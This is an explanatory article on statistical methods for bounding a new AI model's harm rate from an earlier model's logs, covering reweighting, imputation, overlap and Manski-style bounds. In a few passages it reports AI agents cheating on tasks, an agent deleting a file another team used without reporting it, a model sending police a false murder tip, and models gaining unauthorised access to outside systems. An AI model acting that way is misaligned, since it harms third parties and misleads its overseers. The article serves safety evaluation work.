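# Bounding a new AI model's harm rate from an earlier model's logs when the new model acts outside them

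## What an earlier model's logs can and cannot say about a new model

Off-policy evaluation is a area of statistics and machine learning concerned with estimating how one decision rule would perform from records of what a different rule did. Companies use it to compare recommendation systems before any customer sees them. Researchers use it in medicine and advertising, where a live trial can be costly or unethical. An AI developer faces the same problem before releasing a new model. It has logs of what an earlier model did and whether harm followed, and it wants to estimate how often the new model would cause harm.

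The *context* is everything available to the model when it acts: the user's request, the files it has read, and the tools it may call. The *action* is what the model does, such as sending an email or deleting a folder. The *outcome* is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not. A *policy* is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every context. A language model is a policy because it draws its answers at random from a probability distribution. The *logging policy* is the earlier model, which produced the logs, and the *target policy* is the new model. The *harm rate* is the probability that the target policy's action would lead to harm, averaged over the contexts it will encounter.

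In symbols, let p(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in context x, q(a|x) the same probability for the target policy, and μ(x, a) the probability that harm follows action a in context x. Then

harm rate = average over contexts x of Σₐ q(a|x) · μ(x, a).

The developer can compute p and q by running the two models, but it can learn μ only from the logged outcomes. Those outcomes are useful only if three conditions hold. The new model must meet the same mix of contexts as the old one. The outcome of a case must not depend on actions taken in other cases. The recorded context must include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This last condition often fails in medicine, where a doctor may act on information that isn't in the chart. It is more likely to hold for a developer that stores its model's full input.

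### Why the old model's harm rate is no substitute

Measurements of cheating by AI agents give little support for assuming that a new model will do harm about as often as an earlier one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

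A developer would compare its new model with its own previous one. The gaps within one company are smaller than those between rivals, but still too large to ignore. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Gray Swan lists two of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart in November 2026, at 18.6% and 8.0%. These figures are rough, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. They also come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to test for cheating, so they do not transfer to everyday office work. But a developer that had used Opus 5's rate as its estimate for Opus 5.5 would have overestimated the rate by a factor of about three. An overestimate is the safer error, but the next estimate could be too low.

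### Reweighting the logs

The logs hold more than an overall rate, because they show which actions led to harm. If the new model deletes files more often than the old one did, the developer can count each logged deletion more heavily. This is *reweighting*, also known as inverse propensity weighting. The developer multiplies each logged outcome by the action's *importance weight*, q(a|x) divided by p(a|x), and takes the average over all n logged cases:

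estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [q(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the outcome of case i.

For simplicity, this example uses a single context. A user asks the agent to clean up an old shared folder, and the agent can archive the files, delete them, or ask their owner first. The logs contain 1,000 such requests.

| Action | Logging policy | Target policy | Importance weight | Logged cases | Harmful cases | Harmful cases × weight |
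|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 600 | 6 | 3 |
| Delete | 10% | 40% | 4 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Ask first | 30% | 30% | 1 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The old model did harm in 11 of 1,000 cases, or 1.1%. The weighted count of harmful cases is 23, so the estimate for the new model is 2.3%. This estimate doesn't require running the new model on a real folder. It is higher because the new model deletes four times as often, and deletion is the action that most often goes wrong.

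The method works because the logging probability cancels. If an action appears in the logs with probability p and the new model would take it with probability q, its weight is q/p, and multiplying p by that weight gives q. This requires p to be above zero for every action the new model may take, a condition called *overlap*, or positivity. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which the logging policy gives positive probability to every possible action, from a weak form, which requires this only for actions the target policy may take. The weak form is enough to evaluate a single new model, and "overlap" refers to the weak form from here on.

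### What happens at zero

Now suppose the old model never deleted anything, but archived in 70% of cases and asked the owner in the other 30%. The new model is unchanged and still deletes in 40% of cases. The 1,000 logs contain 700 cases of archiving, 7 of them harmful, and 300 of asking the owner, none harmful. Each archiving case gets a weight of 30/70, or about 0.43, so the seven harmful cases count as three and the estimated harm rate is 0.3%. The true rate is still 2.3%, because deletion causes harm one time in twenty.

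The weight of a deletion is 40% divided by zero, but the computer never attempts the division because the logs contain no deletions. The formula runs without an error message and gives the developer a low estimate of the harm rate.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) showed in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that a reweighted estimate falls short of the target policy's true average outcome by exactly the amount that actions outside the logs contribute to it. In the example, that is 40% times 5%, or 2 percentage points. The error arises because reweighting counts the outcome of every action outside the logs as zero. In a recommendation system the outcome is usually a click, so zero is the worst result and the estimate is too cautious. When the outcome is harm, zero is the best result, and the error can only make the new model look safer than it is. In an experiment on training policies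 from logs, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, which makes zero the best value, and the policies that plain reweighting produced became much worse.

The actions missing from the logs are also unlikely to be a random sample. The same paper points out that operators tend to keep a system away from actions with bad results, so bad actions are the ones likely to be missing. For example, if a developer trained the earlier model never to delete shared files, its logs contain no record of how such deletions turn out. Other gaps can be harmless, but the logs don't show which. A more capable model may do something new because it has found a safer way to do a task, such as making a backup first.

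### Filling the gap with a fitted model

The other standard estimator is *imputation*. Here the developer fits a statistical model to the logged cases that predicts the probability of harm from the context and the action. Call the prediction μ̂(x, a). The developer then applies it to whatever the new model would do:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ q(a|xᵢ) · μ̂(xᵢ, a).

The fitted model does not divide by the logging probability, so a probability of zero causes no arithmetical problem. It gives a prediction for deletion just as it does for archiving, but no logged outcome can confirm or refute the prediction for deletion.

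Two analysts might fit different models to the same logs. The first model groups deleting with archiving, since both clear a folder, and predicts harm in 1% of deletions. The second reflects a pattern in the agent's other tasks, such as sending emails, where actions nobody can undo go wrong more often, and it predicts harm in 20% of deletions. Both models match the logged archivings and questions equally well. The overall harm rate, including the 0.3% from archiving, is 0.7% under the first model and 8.3% under the second. The difference comes entirely from the analysts' modelling choices.

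Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, plot the same situation with a single variable on the horizontal axis. All the observations are on the left, where the logging policy acted. A fitted curve matches them closely and continues to the right, where there are no observations. Khan et al. write that there is "no way to guarantee that its predictions there are remotely accurate".

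Imputation often works. In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, filling the gaps with a fitted model's predictions tended to beat filling them with the worst possible reward, but the results deteriorated substantially as they fitted the model on fewer of the input variables. They could measure both effects because they built their logs from fully labelled datasets, which include the correct result of every action, even those the logging policy never took. A developer with real logs doesn't have those labels, and so cannot tell whether its fitted model is good enough for imputation to work.

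Statisticians often combine the two estimators into a *doubly robust* estimator, which starts from the fitted model's predictions and corrects them with reweighted outcomes. If an action is missing from the logs, there is no outcome to correct the prediction, so the estimate for that action is the prediction alone. Sachdeva and colleagues show this by splitting the formula into two parts, one for actions in the logs and one for the rest.

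### Sampling error and lack of identification

Logging for longer reduces only part of the error in reweighting. Douglas and colleagues split the expected squared error into a variance and a squared bias. The variance comes from chance in which actions the logging policy drew and which of them ended badly. Its formula has the number of logged cases in the denominator, so it shrinks as logs accumulate. The bias comes from actions with a logging probability of zero, and it does not depend on the number of cases.

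Two versions of the folder example show the difference between an old model that rarely deletes and one that never does. If the old model deletes in 0.1% of cases, overlap barely holds, and each deletion has a weight of 400. A log of 1,000 cases will contain about one deletion. In roughly nineteen such logs out of twenty, no deletion will have done harm, and the estimate will be near 0.3%. In the twentieth, a harmful deletion counts as 400 cases and pushes the estimate above 40%. More data reduces this error: with a million logged cases, the estimate will usually fall within about 0.3 percentage points of the true 2.3%. If the old model never deletes, the estimate stays near 0.3% whether the log contains a million cases or a billion.

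The first problem is *sampling error*, and the second is lack of *identification*. A quantity is identified if unlimited data from the same source would determine its value. Without overlap, the harm rate is not identified, and even unlimited logs would narrow it only to a range, called the *identified interval*.

Sampling error depends heavily on how the logging policy distributes its choices. In a simulation with 10,000 possible actions, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 cases from a logging policy that concentrated on promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 cases from one that chose uniformly at random. They also note that leaving rare actions out of the logs altogether can reduce the expected squared error, because the bias is bounded but the variance is not. In the extreme case, a logging policy that takes only actions the target policy would never take always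 yields an estimate of exactly zero. They set such solutions aside as uninformative. When the estimate is of a harm rate, it can also be misleading, because a stable zero is the result a developer hopes to see.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this missing information can lead someone who uses reweighting to choose a much worse policy, even with infinite data. In their numerical example, if −1 is read as harm and 0 as no harm, one policy does harm 10% of the time and another 70%. The procedure may select the second policy if at least 60% of that policy's actions lie outside the logs.

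### Splitting the harm rate in two

If one part of the harm rate is within reach of the logs and another is not, the sensible course is to keep them apart. Khan and colleagues do this by writing the quantity of interest, here the harm rate, as a sum:

harm rate = ψ1 + ψ2.

ψ1 is the harm from actions that the logging policy also takes in the same context, and ψ2 is the harm from actions that it does not take there. In the notation above, both are averages over contexts of Σₐ q(a|x) · μ(x, a). For ψ1 the sum runs over actions with p(a|x) above zero, and for ψ2 over actions with p(a|x) equal to zero. The context-action pairs behind ψ2 make up the *unsampled region*, and the share of the new model's actions that falls there is the *unsampled mass*, ρ. In practice the region also has to include pairs that the old model almost never produced, as the deletions at 0.1% suggest.

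Reweighting estimates ψ1 without bias. So does a doubly robust estimator, whose fitted model can be checked against logged outcomes within the sampled region. ψ2 is ρ times the average harm probability of the unsampled actions, and the logs contain no outcomes for those actions. In the version of the folder example without deletions, ψ1 is 0.3 percentage points, ρ is 40%, and ψ2 is 40% of an average that the developer doesn't know. Plain reweighting sets ψ2 to zero, while imputation fills it in with the fitted model's predictions. Khan and colleagues instead state an assumption about how harm behaves outside the logs and compute the smallest and largest ψ2 that it allows.

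Suppose a company sells an office agent that handles email, documents and shared folders for its customers' staff. The company has logged 100,000 actions of the current model, each with its context, the probability the model gave to the action, and a label for whether harm followed. It will release a new model only if that model's harm rate is below 1%. Comparing the two models, the company finds that ρ, the share of cases in which the new model does something the old one never did in such a context, is 8%. Reweighting gives a ψ1 of 0.2 percentage points.

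The sampled actions contribute 0.2 percentage points to the overall harm rate. They make up 92% of all actions, so about 0.22% of them lead to harm. An analyst who applied the reweighting formula and ignored ρ would report a harm rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, and ten million logs would give much the same figure. The limit leaves 0.8 percentage points for ψ2, the contribution of the other 8% of actions, and none of the 100,000 logged outcomes come from those actions.

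## Defining harm and finding where the logs run out

The company's two figures, 0.2 percentage points for ψ1 and 8% for ρ, depend on choices it made before calculating them. It had to decide what counts as one action, what counts as harm, and when an action by the new model is close enough to a logged one to be treated as the same.

### Replies, tool calls and episodes

For a chatbot, harm is naturally counted per reply, since any harm comes from its text. An agent also acts through tools, so its harm can be counted per *tool call*, such as moving a file, or per *episode*, which is everything the agent does between the user's request and its final message.

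Tool calls are short and repetitive, so the logs are likely to contain many that resemble what the new model will do. But each call's context includes the results of earlier calls, so a new model that makes different early calls may later face situations that aren't in the logs. Reviewing calls one at a time can also miss harm. An agent might copy a confidential file into a temporary folder and later share that folder with a client, and a reviewer who saw only one of those calls could find nothing wrong.

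If the unit is an episode, the context is just the user's request, and the label covers the whole sequence of steps. This reduces the overlap between the two models, because they rarely take exactly the same steps through a long task.

The release limit has to use the same unit as the logs. If a task takes twenty calls, a harm rate of 1% per call could mean harm in as many as one task in five. The office company measures harm per tool call, which works reasonably well because most of its customers' requests need only one or two calls.

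### Who decides that harm occurred

A person or another model, called a *grader*, can read the transcript and judge it. The developer can also wait for an observed consequence, such as a customer complaint or a request to restore a deleted file. Human reading is slow and expensive, so human labels are scarce. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) address this shortage in *OTROPE*, a method for evaluating language models from old labels. They note that graders are not always trustworthy, so some human labels are still needed to correct them. Observed consequences are closest to what the developer cares about, but they arrive late, and only if somebody notices them.

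An incident at Anthropic shows how late a label can be. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a tip form. The model filled in the form, posing as someone who might have seen a person matching the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

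The tip is dated July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, because it had gone to spam and nobody had passed it on for vetting.

An analyst who extracted the logs in August and relied on observed consequences would have labelled this case harmless. Waiting longer might not have helped, since the police had nothing to complain about until Anthropic contacted them. Labelling the case by whether the model followed its instructions would also have missed the harm. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did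 not rule out form submissions". A human reader or a grader could have caught it the same day if the definition of harm included giving false information to an authority.

Whether the tip counts as harm depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases the company found as having "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact but did not think this made the matter less serious. A developer has to write down beforehand whether "harm" means damage done or an act that would ordinarily do damage. The second definition is usually better for a release decision, because the developer can label an action the day it happens, whether or not someone else's safeguard, such as a spam filter, prevented the damage.

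Labels can also be missing because nobody looked in the right place. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

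Two-stage labelling is sensible at that scale, but every case the first stage doesn't flag is labelled "no harm" by default, so missed harms always make the measured harm rate too low. A developer can estimate how much is missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged cases. If they read 3,000 and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the harm rate among unflagged cases is below about 0.1%. For the office company, that is a lot of reading for a modest assurance, since 0.1 percentage points is half of its ψ1.

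Because some labels arrive late, the developer needs a waiting period, such as leaving out every case less than 90 days old. This must include cases already known to be harmful, since an analyst who keeps those and drops the recent unlabelled ones will overestimate the rate. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for the police tip but not for the January incident.

### Structural and practical gaps

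Once units and labels are settled, the developer can look for the region the logs don't cover. Statisticians who study environmental exposures have the same problem. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) examines how women's risk of high blood pressure would change if farms near their homes used less pesticide. Five of the seven pesticide classes in the data rise and fall together, with pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.88. A policy that cut only one of these classes would create mixtures that hardly any of the 259 participants had experienced, even though each pesticide's level is common by itself.

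An office agent's logs can have the same kind of gap. The old model may have deleted files thousands of times and worked in department-wide folders thousands of times without ever deleting a file in one of those folders. This gap shows up only when actions and contexts are counted in combination rather than separately.

Koo and colleagues distinguish *structural* gaps, which are combinations that the process behind the data cannot produce, from *practical* gaps, which are combinations that can occur but have few recorded cases nearby. In the folder example, an old model that never deletes leaves a structural gap, and one that deletes in 0.1% of cases leaves a practical gap.

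Whether a language model has structural gaps depends on how the developer samples from it. At each step, the model gives every *token* (a word or piece of a word) a probability above zero. Full-temperature sampling uses these probabilities unchanged, so every possible text has some chance of appearing. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable token, so all the others have zero probability. Truncated sampling drops only the unlikely tokens. A common version, *top-p*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen share, such as 95%.

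Suppose, in the folder example, that each action is a single token and the old model's own probabilities are 60% for archiving, 36% for asking the owner and 4% for deleting. Archiving and asking add up to 96%, so a top-p setting of 95% removes deletion and rescales the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%. The deployed system therefore never deletes, even though the model gives deletion some probability, so the logging policy has to be defined as the model together with its sampling settings. Full-temperature sampling avoids this kind of structural gap but still leaves practical ones, because an action with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 100,000 logs.

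### Drawing the boundary

Practical gaps have no sharp edge, so someone has to choose where to draw one. Koo and colleagues define a *region of adequate positivity*, where they trust the data to determine the average outcome. What the new policy does inside the region counts towards ψ1, and what it does outside counts towards ψ2. Within each category of case, the region must lie inside the range that the data-generating process can produce. It must also be closed (it includes its own edge) and convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). These properties ensure that each case outside the region has exactly one nearest point in it, which Koo and colleagues use to bound the average outcome for that case.

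Their simpler construction is the *convex hull* of the data, the shape a rubber band would take around the observed points. Suppose the office company plots its logged deletions by the number of files deleted and the number of people who share the folder. The old model deleted up to 1,000 files at a time in private folders, and one or two at a time in folders shared by 200 people. The hull includes the straight line between those extremes, so a deletion of 500 files in a folder shared by 100 people counts as supported, though the logs contain nothing like it. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that the hull can extend beyond the true range of the data if that range isn't convex. The hull also includes every outlier, so a single logged deletion of 1,000 files in a folder shared by 200 people would bring the whole upper corner of the plot inside it.

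Their alternative is a *density-trimmed hull*. They estimate how densely the observations lie around each point, discard those in the sparsest areas, and draw the hull around the rest. The outlier then no longer affects the hull, and the estimate inside the region becomes more stable. However, trimming enlarges the unsampled region, which widens the interval for the harm rate. The trimmed hull can also still contain gaps in the data, since a hull around two dense clusters includes the space between them.

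Both constructions work only when the number of numerical variables is manageable, and Koo and colleagues limit their method to a moderate number of dimensions. If a developer represents each text by several hundred numbers, the convex hull of even 100,000 logged texts will contain almost none of the new texts.

A developer that knows the old model's probabilities can separate sampled from unsampled pairs more directly, by treating every pair with p(a|x) below some threshold, such as 0.1%, as unsampled. The trade-off is similar, in that a higher threshold leaves fewer extreme importance weights in ψ1 but moves more of the new model's actions into ψ2. The analyst should fix the threshold before looking at the outcomes, or they will be tempted to adjust it until the result looks good.

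One could also avoid the gap by changing the question, for example by reporting the harm rate only for requests where the two models behave alike. Koo and colleagues mention that statisticians sometimes call this "moving the goalposts". They keep the original question and accept a range as the answer. A developer about to release a new model has good reason to do the same, because the release includes the model's unfamiliar behaviour too.

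### Measuring the unsampled mass with the mean weight

The average importance weight in the logs provides a simple check on how much of the new model's behaviour they miss. Reweighting relies on an identity that Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) state in general form in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. If overlap holds, the average of any quantity under the target policy equals its importance-weighted average under the logging policy. A quantity that always equals 1 has an average of 1 under the target policy, so the importance weights must also average 1 under the logging policy.

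If overlap fails, the logs contain only actions with p(a|x) above zero, and in each context the expected weight is

Σ p(a|x) · [q(a|x) / p(a|x)] = Σ q(a|x),

where both sums run over those actions only. The right-hand side is the share of the new model's actions that the old model could also have taken. Averaged over contexts, it is 1 − ρ. In the folder example where the old model never deletes, the weights add up to 300 for the archivings and 300 for the questions, so the mean over 1,000 cases is 0.6 and ρ is 40%. The office company's mean weight is 0.92, which is how 8% of unsampled mass shows up in logs that contain none of it.

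The mean is an estimate, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the square root of the number of cases. If the company's weights have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.006, and a 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 7% to 9%.

Large weights make the check less reliable. If the old model deletes in 0.1% of cases, the true mean weight is 1, but about 37% of logs with 1,000 cases will contain no deletions. Their mean weight will be near 0.6, just as with a structural gap. This error is useful because those logs contain no information about deletions. A mean near 1 can also mislead, because a log with exactly one deletion has a mean of about 1 even though the estimated harm of deletion depends on that one case.

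A second statistic, the *effective sample size*, reveals such reliance. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. It is about 6 out of 1,000 for the log with one deletion and 840 for the log with none. The developer needs both statistics because 840 looks excellent even though that log contains no deletions.

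The developer can also measure ρ more directly by running the new model on a sample of logged contexts and computing the probability that the old model would have given to each action. This doesn't require carrying out the actions or observing outcomes. If 160 of 2,000 actions have a probability of zero, or below the chosen threshold, the estimate of ρ is 8%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. To compare this figure with the mean weight, the analyst must first set the weights of logged cases below the threshold to zero. The direct method also lists the unsampled actions, which the developer needs to judge them.

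### Long replies and grouped actions

Both checks give discouraging results when the action is a long text. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 500-token reply with a typical token probability of 80% has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Logarithms keep the computer from rounding such numbers to zero, but the ratio of the two models' probabilities can still be extreme. If the new model gives each token a relative 2% higher probability than the old one did, the reply's importance weight is about 20,000, and if it gives each a relative 2% lower probability, the weight is about 1/24,000.

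Xiang and colleagues illustrate the result with 200 simulations, each drawing 1,000 labelled cases from one distribution and 2,000 unlabelled cases from another. When the two distributions are far enough apart, nearly all the weights are close to zero. Reweighting then performs poorly, and so does the doubly robust estimator, because its correction is almost zero. The mean weight would usually be near zero in real logs of long replies too. Formally, ρ is 0% because full-temperature sampling can produce any text, but for practical purposes it is close to 100%.

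Most of this gap is superficial. Two emails that decline the same meeting in different words are different texts but equally harmless. The developer can group such texts and add up their probabilities. It estimates this total by sampling the old model many times in the same context and counting how often the output falls in the group. The office company groups tool calls by which tool they use, how many files they affect, who else uses those files, and whether anyone can undo the change. Its 8% is the unsampled mass that remains after this grouping, and includes actions such as deleting many files at once from a shared folder.

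Grouping assumes that, in a given context, the old and new models' actions within a group are equally likely to cause harm on average. This holds if every action in the group has the same harm probability, but the logs don't guarantee that. Suppose the old model deletes files in 10% of cases, but only files that nobody has opened for a year, and 1% of these deletions do harm. The new model deletes files in 40% of cases. Half of those files are in recent use, where 9% of deletions do harm, so 5% of its deletions are harmful overall. If its other actions add 0.3 percentage points to the harm rate, an analyst who puts all deletions in one group and applies the old 1% would estimate a harm rate of 0.7%, when the true rate is 2.3%. The mean weight would be 1 and wouldn't reveal the error, because the old model's logs include every group the new model uses. Splitting deletions by how recently the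 file was used would show that the old model never deleted files in recent use. Finer groups need a weaker assumption, but they leave more unsampled mass.

Xiang and colleagues use a gradual form of grouping. They convert each prompt and reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then weight the old, labelled cases so that the weighted collection matches the new model's replies as closely as possible. Two models can overlap far more in meaning than in exact wording, and this method had the lowest error in the simulation. But because the weights must add up to one, the method returns a full set of them even when the nearest labelled case is far away. Their mean therefore carries no information about ρ, and the developer has to look at the distances instead. Closeness in meaning may also be a poor guide to harm, since the commands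 to delete a folder and to delete one of its subfolders are almost the same text.

### What else has to hold

Xiang and colleagues draw all the prompts from one distribution, so both models get the same mix of contexts. After a release, the mix may change if users give a more capable model harder tasks or the developer adds a tool. The mean weight doesn't detect such a change, because it compares the two models' actions only in contexts already in the logs.

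The developer must also know the probability that the old system gave each action it took. Xiang and colleagues point out that people who use a model through another company's interface often cannot obtain these probabilities, and that estimating them afterwards takes extra work and adds a source of error. Even a developer with full access can record the wrong number, for example by storing the model's probabilities before truncation. The developer should log the final probability at the time of the action, along with the model version and sampling settings.

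Finally, the logs must not be missing cases that a hidden filter removed. Many systems block dangerous tool calls before they run. If the system doesn't record a blocked call, that action has a positive probability under the old model but never appears in the logs with an outcome. The table shows how such errors affect the mean weight in the folder example. In the first three rows, the new model deletes in 40% of cases, as before.

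| Situation | True unsampled mass | Mean weight | Unsampled mass it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model never deletes, log is correct | 40% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Top-p removes deletion, log holds the probabilities from before truncation | 40% | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Old model tries to delete in 10% of cases, filter blocks it and leaves no record | 40% | 0.67 | 33% |
| Same filter, new model behaves exactly like the old one | 10% | 1.00 | 0% |

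The last row is the most worrying. The two models propose the same actions, so every weight is 1 and the check indicates complete overlap, but nobody has observed what happens when a deletion goes through. This gap doesn't matter if the new model will run behind the same filter, in which case the developer should treat the model and filter together as the policy and record each blocked attempt. If the developer plans to loosen the filter for the new model, the actions it will no longer block belong in the unsampled region. The simplest way to find missing records is to compare the number of tool calls the old model attempted with the number in the log.

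## Bounds that assume nothing about the unsampled region

The office company has no outcomes for 8% of its new model's actions. Sampled actions contribute 0.2 percentage points to the model's harm rate, so the true rate is between 0.2%, if none of the unsampled actions lead to harm, and 8.2%, if all of them do.

### Missing survey answers and missing treatments

Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind for surveys that lose track of some respondents in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (discussion paper 1988, journal article 1989). In his example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 now had a home. An analyst who assumed that the other 42 were housed at the same rate would report 33% (21 out of 64). Manski assumed nothing about the 42, so the share of all 106 men who had a home could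 be anywhere from 20% (21 out of 106, if none of the 42 did) to 59% (63 out of 106, if all of them did).

The calculation rests on the law of total probability, which splits a population into groups and adds up what each contributes:

share with a home = (share found × share with a home among those found) + (share not found × share with a home among those not found).

The survey supplies everything on the right except the last share, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

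Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, extended the argument to treatments. Nobody observes how a patient who had surgery would have done on medication, so that outcome is missing too. The interval for the average outcome if everyone received a given treatment is as wide as the share of people who did not receive it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives both derivations.

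These bounds can be very wide. In the first version of the folder example, the old model deletes in 10% of cases and 5% of its deletions do harm. For a model that always deletes, the treatment bounds would run from 0.5% to 90.5%, because they allow for the possibility that the old model chose when to delete using information that nobody recorded. A developer that stores its model's full input can rule that out, and reweighting then gives a harm rate of 5%. Such a developer lacks outcomes only for actions that the old model never took in that kind of context.

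Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, build on this difference. They estimate the outcome where overlap holds and use the worst case only where it fails. Khan and colleagues describe the same bounds for logged policies. By the law of total probability, the harm rate is ψ1 plus ρ times the harm probability of the unsampled actions. That probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so

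ψ1 ≤ harm rate ≤ ψ1 + ρ.

In the folder example where the old model never deletes, the interval runs from 0.3% to 40.3%. Plain reweighting gives the lower end. The interval contains the true rate of 2.3% and the estimates of 0.7% and 8.3% that two analysts got from different fitted models.

The upper bound is finite only because the outcome has a known maximum. If the company measured harm in dollars, a single unsampled action could in principle cost any amount, and the upper bound would be infinite. *Finite-Sample Non-Parametric Bounds* (Lordan and Nobari, 2025) warns against using the largest value in the data as the maximum, because the interval may then miss the true effect. One solution, from Manski's 1988 paper, is to use the probability that a quantity exceeds a chosen threshold, which always lies between 0 and 1 even if the quantity has no limit. The company could therefore bound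 the share of actions that cost a customer more than, for example, $10,000.

### Two worlds with the same logs

No method can narrow the interval using the logs alone. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in the unsampled region. In one, no unsampled action leads to harm, and the new model's harm rate is ψ1. In the other, every unsampled action leads to harm, and the rate is ψ1 + ρ. The old model never takes these actions, so any set of logs is equally likely in both worlds. A method that always produced a narrower interval would leave out at least one of the two rates, and it would be wrong in that world however many logs it used.

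Every rate in between is also possible. If each unsampled action leads to harm with probability t, the harm rate is ψ1 + tρ, and t can take any value from 0 to 1. The interval therefore contains exactly the rates compatible with the logs, which makes the bounds *sharp*. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) states the general result for the probability of any event when some outcomes are missing.

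The interval's width is ρ, regardless of the number of logged cases. With ten million logs instead of 100,000, the company would know ψ1 more precisely, but the interval would still be 8 percentage points wide.

The width doesn't depend on the outcomes either. Manski noted that researchers can therefore tell how informative the bounds will be for any outcome they might study. A developer can save money by measuring ρ before paying anyone to label transcripts. If ρ is larger than the limit on the harm rate, no set of labels will bring the upper bound below that limit.

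More logs do help with practical gaps. Suppose the old model deleted in 0.1% of cases and the analyst treats every action with a probability below 1% as unsampled. The interval again runs from 0.3% to 40.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05% moves deletion into the sampled region and reduces the width to zero. This is worthwhile with a million logs, which would contain about 1,000 deletions, but not with 1,000 logs, which would contain about one.

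Susmann and colleagues call the width that remains at a given threshold the "identification gap" and balance it against the noise in the estimate. They compute confidence intervals for a range of thresholds and report the narrowest, with a correction that keeps it valid despite the search, so the analyst doesn't have to fix one threshold in advance. Searching over thresholds can't close a structural gap, because an action with probability zero is unsampled at every threshold.

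### Which limits the bounds can certify

The company's 1% limit falls inside the interval of 0.2% to 8.2%, so the logs are not enough to determine whether the new model meets it. The model stays within the limit only if fewer than one in ten of the unsampled actions lead to harm, because the limit is just 0.8 percentage points above the lower bound.

The developer can certify a limit without assuming anything about those actions only if the upper end of the interval is below that limit. This requires ρ to be smaller than the limit minus ψ1.

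| Limit on the harm rate | ρ must be below (if ψ1 is zero) | The same, as actions per 100,000 | ρ must be below (if ψ1 is 0.2 percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | Impossible: ψ1 is already above the limit |
| 10 per 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | Impossible: ψ1 is already above the limit |

The company's ρ is ten times what its limit allows. The stricter limits are even harder to meet, because the upper bound counts every unsampled action as a harm. A developer that tolerates at most ten harms in 100,000 actions can have at most ten unsampled actions in 100,000, even if everything else the model does is safe. Few developers would release a model that differed so little from the old one.

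The lower bound can show that the new model exceeds a harm limit, but not that it stays within one. If ψ1 is 0.2 percentage points, the new model fails a limit of 0.1% no matter what its unsampled actions do. Such failures will be uncommon when harm is rare. The lower bound treats every unsampled action as harmless, so it exceeds the limit only if the new model does too much harm through actions the old model also took. A developer that released the old model probably found those actions safe enough, and ψ1 will stay low unless the new model takes the riskier ones much more often. It does so in the first version of the folder example, where it deletes four times as often as the old model and ψ1 alone is 2.3%.

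The lower bound in the Minneapolis study was useful because it established that at least 20% of the men had found a home. A lower bound of 0.2% on a harm rate is much less useful, because the company would get the same figure for a safe model and for one that does harm in half of its unsampled actions.

### Missing labels in the sampled region

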